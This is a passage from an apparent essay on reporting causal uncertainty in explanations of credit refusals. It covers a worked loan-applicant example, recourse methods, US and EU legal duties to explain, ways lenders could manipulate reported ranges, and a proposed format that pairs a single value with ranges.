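In the bank's records, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have high savings. If income influences savings and the two have no hidden common cause, 80% of people would have high savings if everyone had a high income, and 20% would if everyone had a low income. Among people who now have low income and low savings, between 75% and 100% would have high savings if they had a high income. The records don't determine the exact share because it is a cross-world quantity, which depends on what savings the same person would have at each income. If we assume that a higher income never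 reduces anyone's savings, the share is 75%. But if parents' wealth may influence both income and savings, it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Whether this matters to the applicant depends on how hard the changes are. Suppose the loan is worth 10 to her and, on the same scale, the effort of finding a better job is 2 and the effort of saving enough on her present income is 6. The table compares her options, ignoring the other benefits of a better job.

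| Assumptions | Chance that a better job gets her the loan | Expected value of looking for a job | Value of saving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause, and higher income never reduces savings | 75% | 5.5 | 4 | Job |
| No hidden common cause | 75% to 100% | 5.5 to 8 | 4 | Job |
| Parents' wealth may influence both | 0% to 100% | −2 to 8 | 4 | Saving, by either rule |

The range in the second row doesn't change her decision, so she loses nothing if the bank tells her only the 75%. The range in the third row does change it, because looking for a job has a worse worst case than saving and a larger maximum regret (6 compared with 4). A bank that reported 75% without mentioning the hidden common cause could lead her to make the wrong choice.

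Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true structural equations, even if the causal graph is known. They propose two ways to recommend an action anyway. One puts a probability distribution on the possible equations and estimates how an action would affect the applicant herself. The other estimates the action's average effect on people who resemble her. Both look for the change that takes the least effort and is still likely to succeed, with a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. The applicant therefore receives a single recommendation that takes the uncertainty into account.

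Both methods assume there are no hidden common causes, so they don't cover the situation in the third row. The method for individuals also needs a prior to weigh the possibilities in the second row, because the data fit every value between 75% and 100% equally well.

Sokol and Hüllermeier (2025), in *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability*, note that modelling causal structure is often infeasible and suggest that requiring changes to be realistic and achievable can partly take its place. Such requirements would rule out absurd advice, but they wouldn't help this applicant. Many people in the records have both high incomes and high savings, but that doesn't show that she would join them if her pay rose.

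### Legal duties to explain

Neither US credit law nor the EU's AI Act appears to require a single number for an attribution, so the law does not seem to settle whether lenders should give a range. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons, and stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders therefore have to name factors but not say how much each one mattered. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires lenders to disclose a credit score they relied on, but this score is a prediction, not an attribution.

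The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. The lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. For the applicant with a high income and low savings, low savings are the principal reason either way, because her income has a positive marginal attribution in both comparisons.

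The reasons must also reflect factors the lender considered or scored, so the legal question is about the lender's program. A lender that gives a single marginal attribution, or none, when it states these reasons is not hiding a causal range.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. It gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't mention attributions or ranges. One could argue that an unexplained range isn't clear, or that a single value based on an undisclosed assumption isn't meaningful. Causal uncertainty matters most when lenders tell applicants what to change to be accepted, but neither Article 86 nor Regulation B requires lenders to do this.

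### Manipulating ranges

Manski lists choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion as one of the practices that create unwarranted certainty. Reporting a range doesn't prevent this. A bank that wants to promote its budgeting course could report the range for a hidden cause of strength $\Gamma=2$, which excludes zero, and leave out the range for $\Gamma=3$, which includes zero.

A lender accused of discrimination has the opposite incentive, to report a wide range. It could drop assumptions until the range for a sensitive feature includes zero, and then claim that the evidence is inconclusive.

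Less visible choices also affect the width of a range. Sokol and Hüllermeier point out that uncertainty estimates always depend on assumptions, and that restricting the class of models reduces the uncertainty. For example, a bank could narrow its range by assuming that all effects are linear, and most readers would not notice.

A range might also make an explanation look more rigorous than it is. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found experimentally that padding in an explanation, such as statistics about a model's accuracy, could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. Technical-looking ranges might have a similar effect on readers who don't know what produced them.

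Single values are no harder to manipulate than ranges, because a lender can change how its model behaves on unrealistic inputs or choose whichever rule for sharing joint effects suits it best. A list of assumptions makes manipulation easier to detect, because a sceptical reader can then ask for the result under different ones. A range without such a list is as hard to check as a single number. Regulators could also require all lenders to use the same assumptions, which would stop each lender from choosing its own after seeing the results.

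### A single value with a range beside it

A compromise is to give a single value, state the assumptions behind it and show how much the value could change if they were false. Manski similarly suggests that the Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate for each bill and, if it must also give a single figure, use a convention to place that figure between them. He also recommends starting with what follows from credible assumptions and then showing what stronger ones add.

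For the refused applicant with a high income and low savings, a report for an auditor might look like this:

| Assumptions about income and savings | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income influences savings, with no hidden common cause | +12 | −25 |
| Parents' wealth may also influence both, but can only make the link look stronger | +4 to +12 | −25 to −17 |
| Parents' wealth may also influence both in any way | +4 to +14 | −27 to −17 |
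| The causal direction is unknown too | +4 to +14 | −27 to −17 |

Income has a positive attribution in every row of the table and savings a negative one, so the auditor can rely on those signs without settling the causal questions. Parents' wealth matters more than causal direction here, since allowing for either direction doesn't widen the ranges in the third row. The two attributions always sum to −13, which should be stated in a note.

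The bank should choose the single value carefully because readers are likely to remember it. The value +12 is near the top of its range, whose midpoint is 9. The bank should report +12 if it can defend the assumption that there is no hidden common cause. If it can't, it should either report the range alone or give the midpoint and explain that this is a convention, since the data don't make 9 any more likely than 5 or 13.

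The applicant needs less detail. The bank could tell her that her low savings took about 25 points off her score, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 27 because family wealth may affect both income and savings. It could add that her income counted in her favour whichever figure is right. If she asks what to do next, a range for the likely result of each option would help her more than a range for each attribution.
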